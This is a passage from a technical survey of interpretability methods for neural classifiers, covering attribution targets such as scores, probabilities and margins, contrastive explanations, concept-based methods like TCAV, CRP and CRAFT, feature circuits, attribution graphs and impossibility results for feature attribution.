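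A second reason is that the factor $P_c(1-P_c)$ is close to zero when the network is confident. It is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only about 0.001 at 0.999. The gradient of the log-probability shrinks in a similar way, and *GAUGE* (2026), a method for classifiers that combine several kinds of data, uses the predicted class's score to avoid this. The shrinking affects integrated gradients because points on the path where the network is confident contribute very little to the total. A single gradient map doesn't have this problem, since rescaling the map removes any common factor.

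The log-odds, $\ln\big(P_c/(1-P_c)\big)$, avoid the fading and still include the rivals. Their gradient is the weighted average of margin gradients in the formula above, without the factor in front. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which is about tracing a language model's predictions to its training documents, considers the log-odds.

### Adding the same function to every score

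Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, argue that a single class score is a poor guide to a network's decisions. Their argument has four steps:

1. Adding the same number $g$ to every score multiplies every exponential in the softmax function by $e^g$. This factor cancels in the division, so the probabilities stay the same.
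2. The number can differ from image to image. For any function $g(x)$, we can define a second network with the scores $\tilde{S}_c(x) = S_c(x) + g(x)$. It gives the same probabilities as the first network on every image, and so makes the same decisions.
3. The gradients of its scores are different: $\nabla\tilde{S}_c = \nabla S_c + \nabla g$.
4. Since $g$ can be any function, the second network's saliency maps can look like almost anything.

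For example, suppose that a network distinguishes foxes from wolves using two measurements, the amount of pointed ear and the amount of sky. The fox score is three times the ear measurement, and the wolf score equals the ear measurement. The second network adds $g = 10 \times \text{sky}$ to both. For a photograph with 1 unit of ear and 0.5 units of sky, the results are:

| Quantity | First network | Second network |
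|---|---|---|
| Fox score | 3 | 8 |
| Wolf score | 1 | 6 |
| Probability of "fox" | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gradient of the fox score (ear, sky) | (3, 0) | (3, 10) |
| Gradient of the wolf score (ear, sky) | (1, 0) | (1, 10) |
| Gradient of the fox-minus-wolf margin (ear, sky) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

The saliency map for the second network's fox score is brightest over the sky, but changing the sky can never change the network's decision. If instead $g = -3 \times \text{ear}$, the fox score is zero on every image and its saliency map is blank, even though the ears still decide the class.

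The margin does not depend on $g$ because $g$ cancels when we subtract one score from the other. The probabilities determine the margin, since $S_a - S_b = \ln(P_a/P_b)$. So two networks that always give the same probabilities have the same margins and the same margin gradients.

The sky does raise the second network's fox score, so the map is correct about that score. The argument shows only that we can't treat the map as an explanation of why the network chose "fox". Srinivas and Fleuret go further when they conclude that individual scores and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

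Gradients based on probabilities can also change greatly when the probabilities barely change. Srinivas and Fleuret consider adding a tiny, rapid ripple, $\epsilon\sin(mx)$, to the training loss, which is the negative log-probability of the correct class. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its derivative can change by 10. The ripple changes the probabilities slightly, whereas adding $g$ leaves them exactly the same.

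### Score gradients as descriptions of a class

If score gradients can be arbitrary, it is puzzling that they often highlight sensible parts of a photograph. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that a classifier's scores also contain a rough model of what each class looks like. Suppose that all classes are equally common, and treat the score as the logarithm of how probable an image is within its class, up to a constant:

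$$p(x \mid c) \propto e^{S_c(x)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \nabla \log p(x \mid c) = \nabla S_c(x).$$

Applying Bayes' rule to these probabilities gives the softmax function, so this reading is consistent with how the network classifies. Under this reading, the score's gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical of foxes, including changes that would make it equally more typical of wolves. Adding $g$ changes how common each image is under the implicit model, but not its class.

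They hypothesised that gradients look sensible when this implicit model resembles real images. To test this, they trained four versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The first was trained in the ordinary way. The second used score matching, which trains the score gradients to fit the distribution of the training images. The third used a penalty with the opposite effect, and the fourth used a penalty that kept its gradients small. They then followed each network's score gradient to construct images of the classes, and checked how often a separate classifier recognised the intended class.

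| Network | Accuracy on photographs | Constructed images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Opposite of score matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Small gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |

They also replaced the pixels that each network's saliency map ranked as least important and measured the remaining accuracy. The networks with score matching or small gradients kept the most accuracy, and the network with the opposite penalty kept the least. Surprisingly, saliency maps from the two best networks were better than the ordinary network's own maps at identifying pixels that the ordinary network did not need. A good map may therefore depend heavily on what the images look like, and not only on the network it is supposed to explain.

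These results support a link between the implicit model and the quality of the gradients, but they don't establish why ordinary networks have sensible gradients. The network with small gradients wasn't trained to model the data, yet it produced the most recognisable images, so smoothness may be part of the cause. The ordinary network's implicit model was also poor, since it rated noisy images as more probable than real photographs.

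### How arbitrary the scores of trained networks are

One reply to Srinivas and Fleuret is that nobody adds an arbitrary $g$ to a network, and that training may remove most of the freedom to do so. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) provides evidence for this, although it is about training, not saliency maps. In the last layer, each class has its own list of weights for the hidden activations. Adding the same list to every class's weights adds the same amount to every score, so the loss doesn't change and its gradient never moves the weights in that direction. Weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, does shrink this shared part of the weights. Kunin and colleagues derived that the weights, summed over all classes, shrink by the factor $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay and $t$ is the number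 of training steps times the learning rate. Measurements on VGG-16 matched this almost perfectly.

Once that sum reaches zero, the average score over all classes is the same for every image, so no $g$ that varies between images can be present. Apart from a constant, each score is then the average of that class's margins over all the classes:

$$S_c - \bar{S} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j}(S_c - S_j),$$

where $\bar{S}$ is the average score and $C$ is the number of classes. The score of an ordinary trained network can therefore say something about the decision after all.

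The reply has limits. Training may stop before the decay finishes. In a setting like Kunin and colleagues' (100 passes through 100,000 images, in batches of 256, at a learning rate of 0.1), their formula implies that a decay strength of 0.0001 removes only about a third of the sum, while 0.005 removes practically all of it. Without weight decay, an idealised version of training leaves the sum at its random starting value. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) proves that these sums are the only independent quantities that such training always preserves in the classification layer. Someone could also still add a $g$ to mislead an auditor.

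Researchers can remove any $g$ by subtracting the average score from each class score. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) does the equivalent in language models, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the softmax probabilities. The resulting score still doesn't explain a close choice between two classes. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, shih-tzu has a weight of one thousandth in the average, so almost all the evidence that husky and shih-tzu share remains in the husky score.

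### Tests of the different targets

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated a 2022 study by Wang and Wang that compared these targets on image classifiers. They changed photographs by at most 0.003 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, following one of four gradients. In nine networks, following the gradient of the score mainly raised the score. Following the gradient of the weighted average of margins, or of the margin over the strongest rival, raised the probability and the accuracy. The gradient of the margin over the average of all the other classes had much the same effect as the gradient of the score, as one would expect if each rival counts for so little.

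They then used Grad-CAM, without its final ReLU, on photographs of birds for which the network's second choice had a probability above 0.1. On average, the second choice had 0.29 of the top two classes' combined probability. They blurred everything except the regions that a map marked as evidence for the second choice. This raised its average share to 0.46 with maps for the score and to 0.76 with maps for the probability. The test measures the choice between two classes, so it favours the probability, which also depends on the other class's score, but it shows that the difference between the targets can be large enough to matter.

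The best target for finding important pixels seems to depend on the method and the test. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) trained networks to switch to a chosen class whenever an image contained a hidden trigger, so they knew which pixels a good map should highlight. Methods in the Grad-CAM family tended to do better with probabilities, while integrated gradients and related methods did better with scores. But *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that its variant of integrated gradients did worse with scores in all nine settings. Its test inserts and deletes pixels instead of checking whether the map highlights a known trigger, which may explain the disagreement.

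In language models, explanations can differ even between a probability and its logarithm. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) applied integrated gradients to a model's answers to 120 questions and ranked the tokens (words or word pieces) in each prompt by importance. For the same output token, the correlation between rankings was 0.57 for score and log-probability, 0.62 for score and probability, and 0.47 for log-probability and probability.

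The two targets can disagree, as in the last figure, even though their gradients at any one input are proportional: $\nabla P_c = P_c \nabla \log P_c$. $P_c$ changes along the path that integrated gradients follows, so the two targets weight parts of the path differently. Some of the disagreement may also be numerical error. In another of Nguyen's tests on this model, the attributions missed the true change in the score by a median of 47% or more, even with 200 steps along the path.

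### Asking "why P rather than Q?"

Philosophers and social scientists have argued that people usually want contrastive explanations, which answer the question "why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened (the fact) and Q is an alternative (the foil). For example, your car being under repair explains why you took the train rather than driving, but not why you travelled rather than staying at home. Your need to travel is a cause of the train journey, but it would have been just as much a cause of driving, so it can't explain why you chose the train over the car.

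Evidence that raises both class scores equally cancels out in the margin, the difference between the two scores. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) gives an example with a photograph of a zebra and an elephant. A method that passes a class score back through the layers produced the same map for both classes, highlighting both animals. A contrastive version highlighted only the zebra for "zebra". *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) also adapts heat maps for image classifiers to questions of the form "Why P, rather than Q?".

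### Beagles and English foxhounds

Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, explain margins in terms of visual concepts instead of pixels. For each class, they extract ten concepts, each a direction in a late layer of the network. They then use integrated gradients to divide the margin among these concepts, starting from a baseline with no concepts present. The margin is the target's score minus the foil's, so a concept's contribution to the margin is its contribution to the target's score minus its contribution to the foil's. For instance, a concept that adds 2 to the beagle score and 3 to the English foxhound score contributes −1 to the margin for beagle over foxhound.

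The network, a ResNet50, often confuses beagles with foxhounds. Concept 2, one of the ten beagle concepts, contributed strongly negatively to the beagle's margin, so it favoured the foxhound. Someone reading the standard importance ranking could easily have mistaken it for evidence for "beagle". Concept 9 was important for "beagle" in general but much less so for telling a beagle from a foxhound. Against the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with the beagle less often, more of the same ten concepts clearly favoured the beagle.

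The comparison with standard importance changes both the target and the type of score. Standard scores measure how much the output varies with a concept and are never negative, so they could not have shown a concept counting against a class with any target. Comparing signed contributions to the beagle score with signed contributions to the margin better isolates the effect of the target. Visser and colleagues make this comparison by splitting each contribution between the beagle and foxhound scores. Several important concepts raised both scores considerably, and these effects partly cancelled in the margin.

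Visser and colleagues tested the method more widely by removing the two top-ranked concepts from the network's activations for 202 pairs of classes. This moved the margin in the predicted direction more than removing random concepts did. The method also outperformed the standard ranking, most clearly for concepts that favoured the foil. That is a modest achievement, because the standard ranking was not designed to predict margins, but the result does show that the contributions have the right direction. They advise caution about the exact size of the contributions because the ten concepts reproduce the layer's activations imperfectly.

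The concepts are also rather coarse. Removing the top contrastive concepts for the beagle and the foxhound also changed how strongly the network favoured dogs over everything else, so the concepts that best separate the two breeds still contain much of what the breeds share.

### Sorting saliency maps by question

A foil can also be a group of classes. In the taxonomy Elisha and colleagues proposed in 2025, the reference frame is what the explanation compares the prediction with. A contrastive explanation has a foil, unlike a pointwise one. The taxonomy also includes granularity, which is whether the question concerns one class or a group.

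| | Question about a class | Question about a group |
|---|---|---|
| **Pointwise** | Why sports car? | Why car? |
| **Contrastive** | Why sports car and not convertible? Why sports car and not other cars? | Why car and not truck? |

Existing tests mostly covered the pointwise question about a class, so Elisha and colleagues devised a test for each of the other four questions. All four tests black out the most highlighted pixels in steps, from 10% to 90% of the image, and record how the relevant probabilities change. For "Why car and not truck?", blacking out the pixels that a good map highlights lowers the probabilities of the car classes and raises those of the truck classes.

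The researchers ran these tests on four networks and three collections of photographs. Iterated Integrated Attributions, a method that combines gradients from several layers, consistently did best. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, it scored 25.1 for explaining the choice between two classes, compared with 22.6 for Grad-CAM and 13.5 for integrated gradients. Scores were higher for questions about groups than about classes, and the researchers suggest that groups are easier to explain.

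The numbers are weak evidence for that suggestion, because each test combines different probabilities. The test for "Why car?" averages the fall in probability over all the classes in the group, and the groups came from categories with at least five classes. The class probabilities add up to at most 100%, so the average fall could not exceed 20 percentage points, and the reported scores of about 46 must be on some other scale.

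On ImageNet, the methods ranked in the same order for all four questions in every network. The researchers had adapted each method to each question, so this comparison doesn't show how much worse a map does on a question it wasn't made for. Measuring that would require scoring an ordinary "Why husky?" map on "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and comparing it with a map made for the second question.

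## Explaining a class score through internal features

A heat map shows where the evidence for a class lies but not what the network detected there, and a description of what activates a hidden unit doesn't show whether the unit affected the class score. Several methods try to show both what the network detected and whether it affected the score by treating internal features as a step between the image and the class score.

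### Testing a concept chosen in advance

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, start from a concept that the researcher chooses, such as "striped". Their method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), measures how consistently the concept raises a class score:

1. Collect photographs of striped things and some random photographs, and record the activations that both sets produce in one layer.
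2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector $v$ is the direction of length 1 that is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the striped examples.
3. For each photograph of a class, such as zebra, compute $\nabla S_c(a)\cdot v$, which is how fast the class score rises as the activations $a$ move along $v$.
4. Report the share of the class's photographs for which this number is positive.

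Suppose that a layer has two units, and that striped photographs produce activations around (5, 4) and random ones around (1, 1). If both groups are equally spread out in every direction, $v$ points along the line between their centres, (4, 3). Rescaled to length 1, it is (0.8, 0.6). Five zebra photographs might then give these results:

| Zebra photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | Derivative along $v$ |
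|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.2 |
| 2 | (3, −1) | 1.8 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 0.6 |
| 4 | (1, −1) | 0.2 |
| 5 | (1, −2) | −0.4 |

Four of the five derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. Only their signs affect this score, so if all five derivatives were 0.2, it would be 1 even though stripes would hardly affect the zebra score. A high TCAV score therefore means that a concept's effect is consistent, but the effect may be small. TCAV also measures the effect on a single class score, so in the toy tiger network "grass" would get a TCAV score of 1 for tiger even though it plays no part in the choice of tiger over tabby.

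Even a random set of photographs produces a direction. To guard against meaningless directions, Kim and colleagues typically train the classifier 500 times with different random photographs, and reject the concept unless its scores differ reliably from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, this test removed a misleadingly high score for "dotted" in zebras. Concepts that passed included "red" for fire engines and, more worryingly, "female" for aprons.

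"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" tested TCAV on networks whose behaviour could be checked. The researchers wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. Accuracy on photographs without captions showed how much each network relied on the picture, and the TCAV scores closely matched this. When 50 people judged from saliency maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Nobody did the task with TCAV scores, so the study is evidence against those saliency maps but doesn't measure how much TCAV helps people.

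### Floppy ears and the Labrador score

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody thinks of. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* starts from the network's own channels instead, and pairs each one with an image optimised to activate it. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, some of the most active channels in GoogLeNet have images that look like floppy ears, dog snouts or fur. Attribution estimates how much each channel contributed to the "Labrador retriever" score by multiplying the channel's activation by the derivative of the score with respect to that activation.

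This calculation gives one number for each channel at each position, which is too many to read, so researchers add them up. The table shows made-up contributions for three channels and two positions.

| Position | Floppy ear | Pointed ear | Fur | Total for the position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 3 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| Body | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total for the channel** | 3 | −2 | 3 | 4 |

A heat map made from the position totals would be equally bright over the head and the body. It would hide that the head contains strong evidence for a Labrador and some evidence against one. The channel totals show both kinds of evidence but not where they occur.

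The article compromises by combining channels and positions that behave alike into a few groups. A researcher has to compute new groups for every image, and can choose groups that best reproduce the activations, the gradient or the attributions, depending on which they want to explain.

The article calls its displays speculative and reports no test of whether they help people. The displays depend on each channel having a consistent meaning across images, which polysemantic channels don't have. They also depend on the attribution being right. That is a fairly safe assumption between adjacent layers, where the relationship is nearly linear, but for layers further apart the article bases it on its authors' experience.

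### Relevance that passes through one channel

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) draws a separate heat map for each internal feature. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, build it on an older method that starts with the class score and passes it down through the layers as "relevance". If unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$, and input $i$ adds $z_{ij}$ to its weighted sum, that input receives

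$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j.$$

CRP does the same, but at a chosen layer it passes relevance through only one channel. On the toy tiger photograph, 1.8 of the tiger score of 2.6 comes through $h_1$ and 0.8 through $h_2$. Passing relevance only through $h_1$, with no share for its bias, gives stripes 1.125 and fur 0.675. Passing it only through $h_2$ gives grass 0.8. An ordinary heat map adds these two maps, so a reader can't see that stripes and fur contributed through one feature and grass through another.

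To show what a channel represents, CRP displays the photographs in which the channel was most relevant to a class, rather than those that activated it most. The two sets can differ because an active channel may count against a class. In a VGG-16 network, several channels responded to buttons on both remote controls and laptops. The channels for round buttons counted towards "remote control" and against "laptop", while one for keyboard-style buttons did the opposite.

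Achtibat and colleagues tested the method in a user study with two classifiers, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the image. For each type of explanation, 25 online workers judged whether the border had affected a prediction.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example photographs | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
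| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Participants rated CRP the least clear of the five methods in the study. Those who saw integrated gradients were the most confident but performed worst, so how clear or convincing an explanation feels is a poor guide to its usefulness. The participants knew about the border beforehand, which made the task easier than discovering an unexpected cue.

### Factorising a layer into concepts

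A single channel may respond to several things, so Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, look for directions instead. They take images that the network assigned to a class, rightly or wrongly, cut them into smaller crops and record each crop's activations in one layer. They then approximate the table of activations $A$ as a product of two smaller tables, $A \approx UW^{\mathsf T}$, in which no number is negative. This is called non-negative matrix factorisation. With three crops and three units, it might give

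$$
\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 3\\ 2 & 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}
=
\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.
$$

The two rows on the far right are the concepts, and the table before them shows how much of each concept a crop contains. The third crop contains both. The second unit is part of both concepts, so on its own it would look polysemantic. Such a factorisation is generally not unique, and the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have the same problem.

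To measure a concept's importance, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1 and observes how much the class score $Y$ varies. The total Sobol index of concept $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid \text{all the other random numbers})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

If the class score for the third crop is three times the amount of the first concept plus the amount of the second, the indices are 0.9 and 0.1, because variance grows with the square of the weight. A weight of −3 on the first concept would also give 0.9, so the index doesn't show whether a concept counts for or against the class.

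Finally, CRAFT traces each concept back to the pixels and draws a heat map for it. A ResNet50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". The two concepts CRAFT identified as most influential were "dirt", which is common in photographs of shovels, and "ski pants", which people often wear to clear snow. An ordinary heat map had not revealed either concept.

Fel and colleagues then measured how well explanations help people predict a network's output on new images. Participants first studied a few images with the network's predictions and one type of explanation. Their accuracy, averaged over three sessions, was:

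| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Types of leaf | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Gradient saliency map | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT, concepts and heat maps | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

Combining the concepts with heat maps clearly helped on the first task, where people had to discover a bias in the network. On the leaf task, the full method was barely better than a plain gradient map. No method helped on the fox task, and people did worse with CRAFT than without any explanation.

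### Circuits of sparse features

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) describe a circuit as a subnetwork responsible for a specific behaviour. Researchers usually draw it as a graph that leads to an output, with features as nodes and the effects of one feature on another as edges.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built such graphs from SAE features in Pythia-70M, a small language model. Their main example is the choice of "is" after "The teacher" and "are" after "The teachers". The target $m$ is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is", which makes it a margin. A node's effect is the change in $m$ when the researchers run the model on one phrase but give the node the activation it has on the other. Testing every node separately would take too long, so they use the same linear approximation as a gradient saliency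 map, applied to the node's activations on the two phrases, $a$ and $a_{\text{other}}$:

$$\text{effect} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a_{\text{other}} - a).$$

In practice, they average the gradient over ten steps between the two activations, as in integrated gradients. They then estimate the edges in a similar way and keep only the largest effects.

To check a circuit, the researchers held everything outside it at its average activation and measured how much of the model's performance remained. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance on subject–verb agreement, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

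That comparison favors the features. The SAEs fail to reconstruct 1–15% of the variance in the activations, and the graph includes this remainder as error nodes. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that each error node can carry far more information than one neuron, because it contains a list of numbers. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The circuit they examined in detail, for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", had 86 nodes but accounted for only 21% of the performance.

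Even incomplete circuits can be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions from data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person looked through the classifier's circuit for features that seemed irrelevant to profession, and the researchers ablated those features. On balanced data, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the share of answers that followed gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%. The feature descriptions must have been accurate enough to act on, at least for this task.

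### Attribution graphs and the replacement model

An SAE finds features in a layer's activations but doesn't show how an MLP block computes one set of features from another. A transcoder does this by predicting the block's output from its input, using sparse features in between. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

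$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ is the list of feature activations at layer $\ell'$, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of the MLP block at layer $\ell$.

Swapping the transcoder in for every MLP block produces a "replacement model". For an 18-layer language model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, and its replacement model chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. (The test left out prompts that the original got wrong or found very easy.)

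Half is too low for explaining individual answers, so the researchers correct the replacement model separately for each prompt. They add error terms to make up for what the transcoder got wrong, and freeze the attention patterns at their original values. The corrected model's output then matches the original's exactly. These corrections guarantee the match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

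The attribution graph describes this corrected model. An edge's value is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a weight, so a feature with activation 2 and a weight of 1.5 adds 3 to the input of the later feature. The researchers then prune the graph, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and leaves a graph that explains a fifth less of the behaviour.

For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate paths for the last digit of the sum and for its approximate size. To test this, the researchers reversed the sign of the features that detect the final 6 in 36. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, so the change affected only the last digit.

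Error nodes limit what a graph can explain, because the graph shows their effects but not their causes. On one example prompt, features linked 61% of the influence on the output back to words in the prompt, and the rest began at error nodes. When Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

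Freezing attention also leaves part of the explanation out. When asked to choose the year the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly picked option B. The graph traced this answer to a feature that is active after "(b)", but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year.

Experiments on the original models give the graphs moderate support. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. But when the researchers made the same change in both the corrected and the original model, the effects were similar one layer later and diverged increasingly after that. Long chains in a graph are therefore less reliable than short ones. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for other models and said the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps.

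### Transcoders in vision transformers

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, applied the same technique to CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with class names. Its image encoder has one token for each patch of the image and a summary token that provides the final result. On photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, replacing the MLP outputs had these effects on accuracy:

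| Layers replaced | Summary token only | All tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Last 5 | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| All 12 | 80.9% | 68.9% |

The summary-token results are less impressive than they look because the original MLP blocks still process every patch, and attention carries their outputs to the summary token. When the transcoder also processes the patches, its errors build up from layer to layer.

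The researchers also scored how much each layer's features contributed to the output of the final MLP block. Dropping the top-scoring layer's contribution lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the top four layers' contributions preserved accuracy. The pattern was weaker on CIFAR-100, where keeping the top four gave 60.0% and dropping the top one gave 59.7%. Because these scores rank whole layers by their contribution to an internal output, they don't yet connect a visual feature such as a floppy ear to the class score for "Labrador". The study also leaves attention unexplained.

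### Two places to go wrong

An explanation of a class score is easier to test if it names the internal feature that links the image to the score. For example, if a "dirt" feature raised the shovel score, adding dirt to photographs of rakes should raise their shovel scores too. We couldn't make that prediction from a heat map that only highlights the ground.

But the explanation can now fail in two ways, because either the feature's description or the estimate of its effect may be wrong. Suppose a chain has three features and three links, counting the last link to the output, and each description and link has a 90% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the whole chain has only a 53% chance of being right. Ablation can reveal a wrong link, but it can't confirm a feature's description. A direction described as "dirt" might represent any rough grey surface, and ablating it could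 still change the shovel score.

Researchers can mislabel features even under good conditions. Ameisen and colleagues could check their arithmetic features on every sum of two numbers below 100, a complete check that few visual concepts allow. They found that they had mislabelled several features by relying on example texts. For instance, they had taken a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" to be one for any sum ending in 5.

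Most of these explanations also cover only one input or a narrow task. TCAV describes a whole class, but only for the concept being tested. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" to see how far features carry over between prompts. No single feature was active on all twelve, so a graph that correctly explains "during" in one sentence may show the wrong features for another.

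## The argument that no single method explains a whole network

A description of what activates a unit, a heat map for a class score and an explanation of a margin can all be correct for the same network, and none of them can replace the others. This suggests a general argument:

1. Every explanation has a target, covers some range of inputs and takes some form, such as a heat map or a sentence.
2. The answer for one target, range and form does not in general settle the answer for another.
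3. An answer short enough for a person to understand leaves out part of the network's computation.

Therefore, no single answer that a person can understand covers every question about the network.

The conclusion is that no single answer explains a whole network, even if one algorithm produces all the answers. Integrated gradients, for example, can explain a class score, a margin or a hidden unit's activation. A researcher could run it on every target in a network, but it would give a different answer for each one, and someone would still have to choose which answers to read.

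The toy tiger network shows why the argument needs its last premise. Four equations describe that network completely, and anyone can work out from them how grass affects a hidden unit, the tiger score or the margin. If a large network had an equally short description, the conclusion could be false even though the first two premises were true.

### A complete causal account

An explanation of a network has to select what to describe, because nobody can take in a full list of the weights. One objection is that a complete account of the causes and effects inside a network would answer every question about it, so nobody would need to choose a target first. But the weights already provide such an account, and it is too long to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, link understanding to compression, since a good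 explanation uses regularities to describe many observations briefly and to predict new ones. Brevity alone isn't enough, because a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also propose that every network has one idealised "ur-explanation", the computations it performs on the representations it has learned. This seems to conflict with the argument that no single method explains a whole network. In their account, an explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. Two explanations can therefore predict the same outputs but differ in faithfulness.

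If Ayonrinde and Jaburi are right, there is a fact about how a network computes its output, and some explanations get it wrong. But we still have to choose a question. They define the ur-explanation for a particular distribution of inputs, so it covers only those inputs. And even in the toy network, where we know the whole computation, grass matters to the tiger score but not to the margin. Separately, they conjecture that people could understand the ur-explanation of a large network, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

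The choice of question also determines what a good method should do. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, require a method to give the same attributions to any two networks that produce the same output for every input, even if their weights differ. Leavitt and Morcos, in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, reply that this is desirable only if the researcher cares only about inputs and outputs. For someone who wants to know how the hidden layers differ, identical attributions would be a defect.

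### What an attribution allows a person to infer

Integrated gradients and SHAP, another attribution method, divide the difference between the output for an input and the output for a baseline among the input's features. People often use the results to predict how the output would change if one feature changed a little, which is a different question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials that took near-zero attributions to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

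Three functions of a single input $x$ show why this can go wrong. The baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1. With only one input, completeness makes the attribution equal to $f(1) - f(0)$.

| Function | Value at 0 | Value at 1 | Attribution | Effect of raising $x$ slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| $\min(3x,\ 2-x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| $\max(x,\ 1-x)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | Output rises |

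The first two functions have the same attribution but respond to the change in opposite ways. The first and third are identical near 1 but have different attributions. It would be wrong to conclude from the third function's attribution of zero that $x$ doesn't matter.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the problem is general under these conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.
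- The input can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline puts some weight outside the range of changes in question.
- The possible networks include ones that behave in either of the two ways under comparison within that range and continue in straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide which of two behaviours a network has near the input, such as rising or falling. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting one behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability of not reporting it when the network has the other. Both are measured on the least favourable network. The theorem states that

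$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip reaches this limit, since its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.5. The proof works by keeping the function fixed near the input and changing it elsewhere to give the attribution any desired value, much as in the table.

The inference does succeed in some cases. In a linear model, most attribution methods correctly show how the output depends on each input. For sufficiently small changes, the plain gradient perfectly separates networks that respond noticeably to an input from those that barely respond. For larger changes, one can simply run the network many times. If the output can't change faster than $L$ times the input, then $n$ random changes of up to $\delta$ will detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with a probability of

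$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

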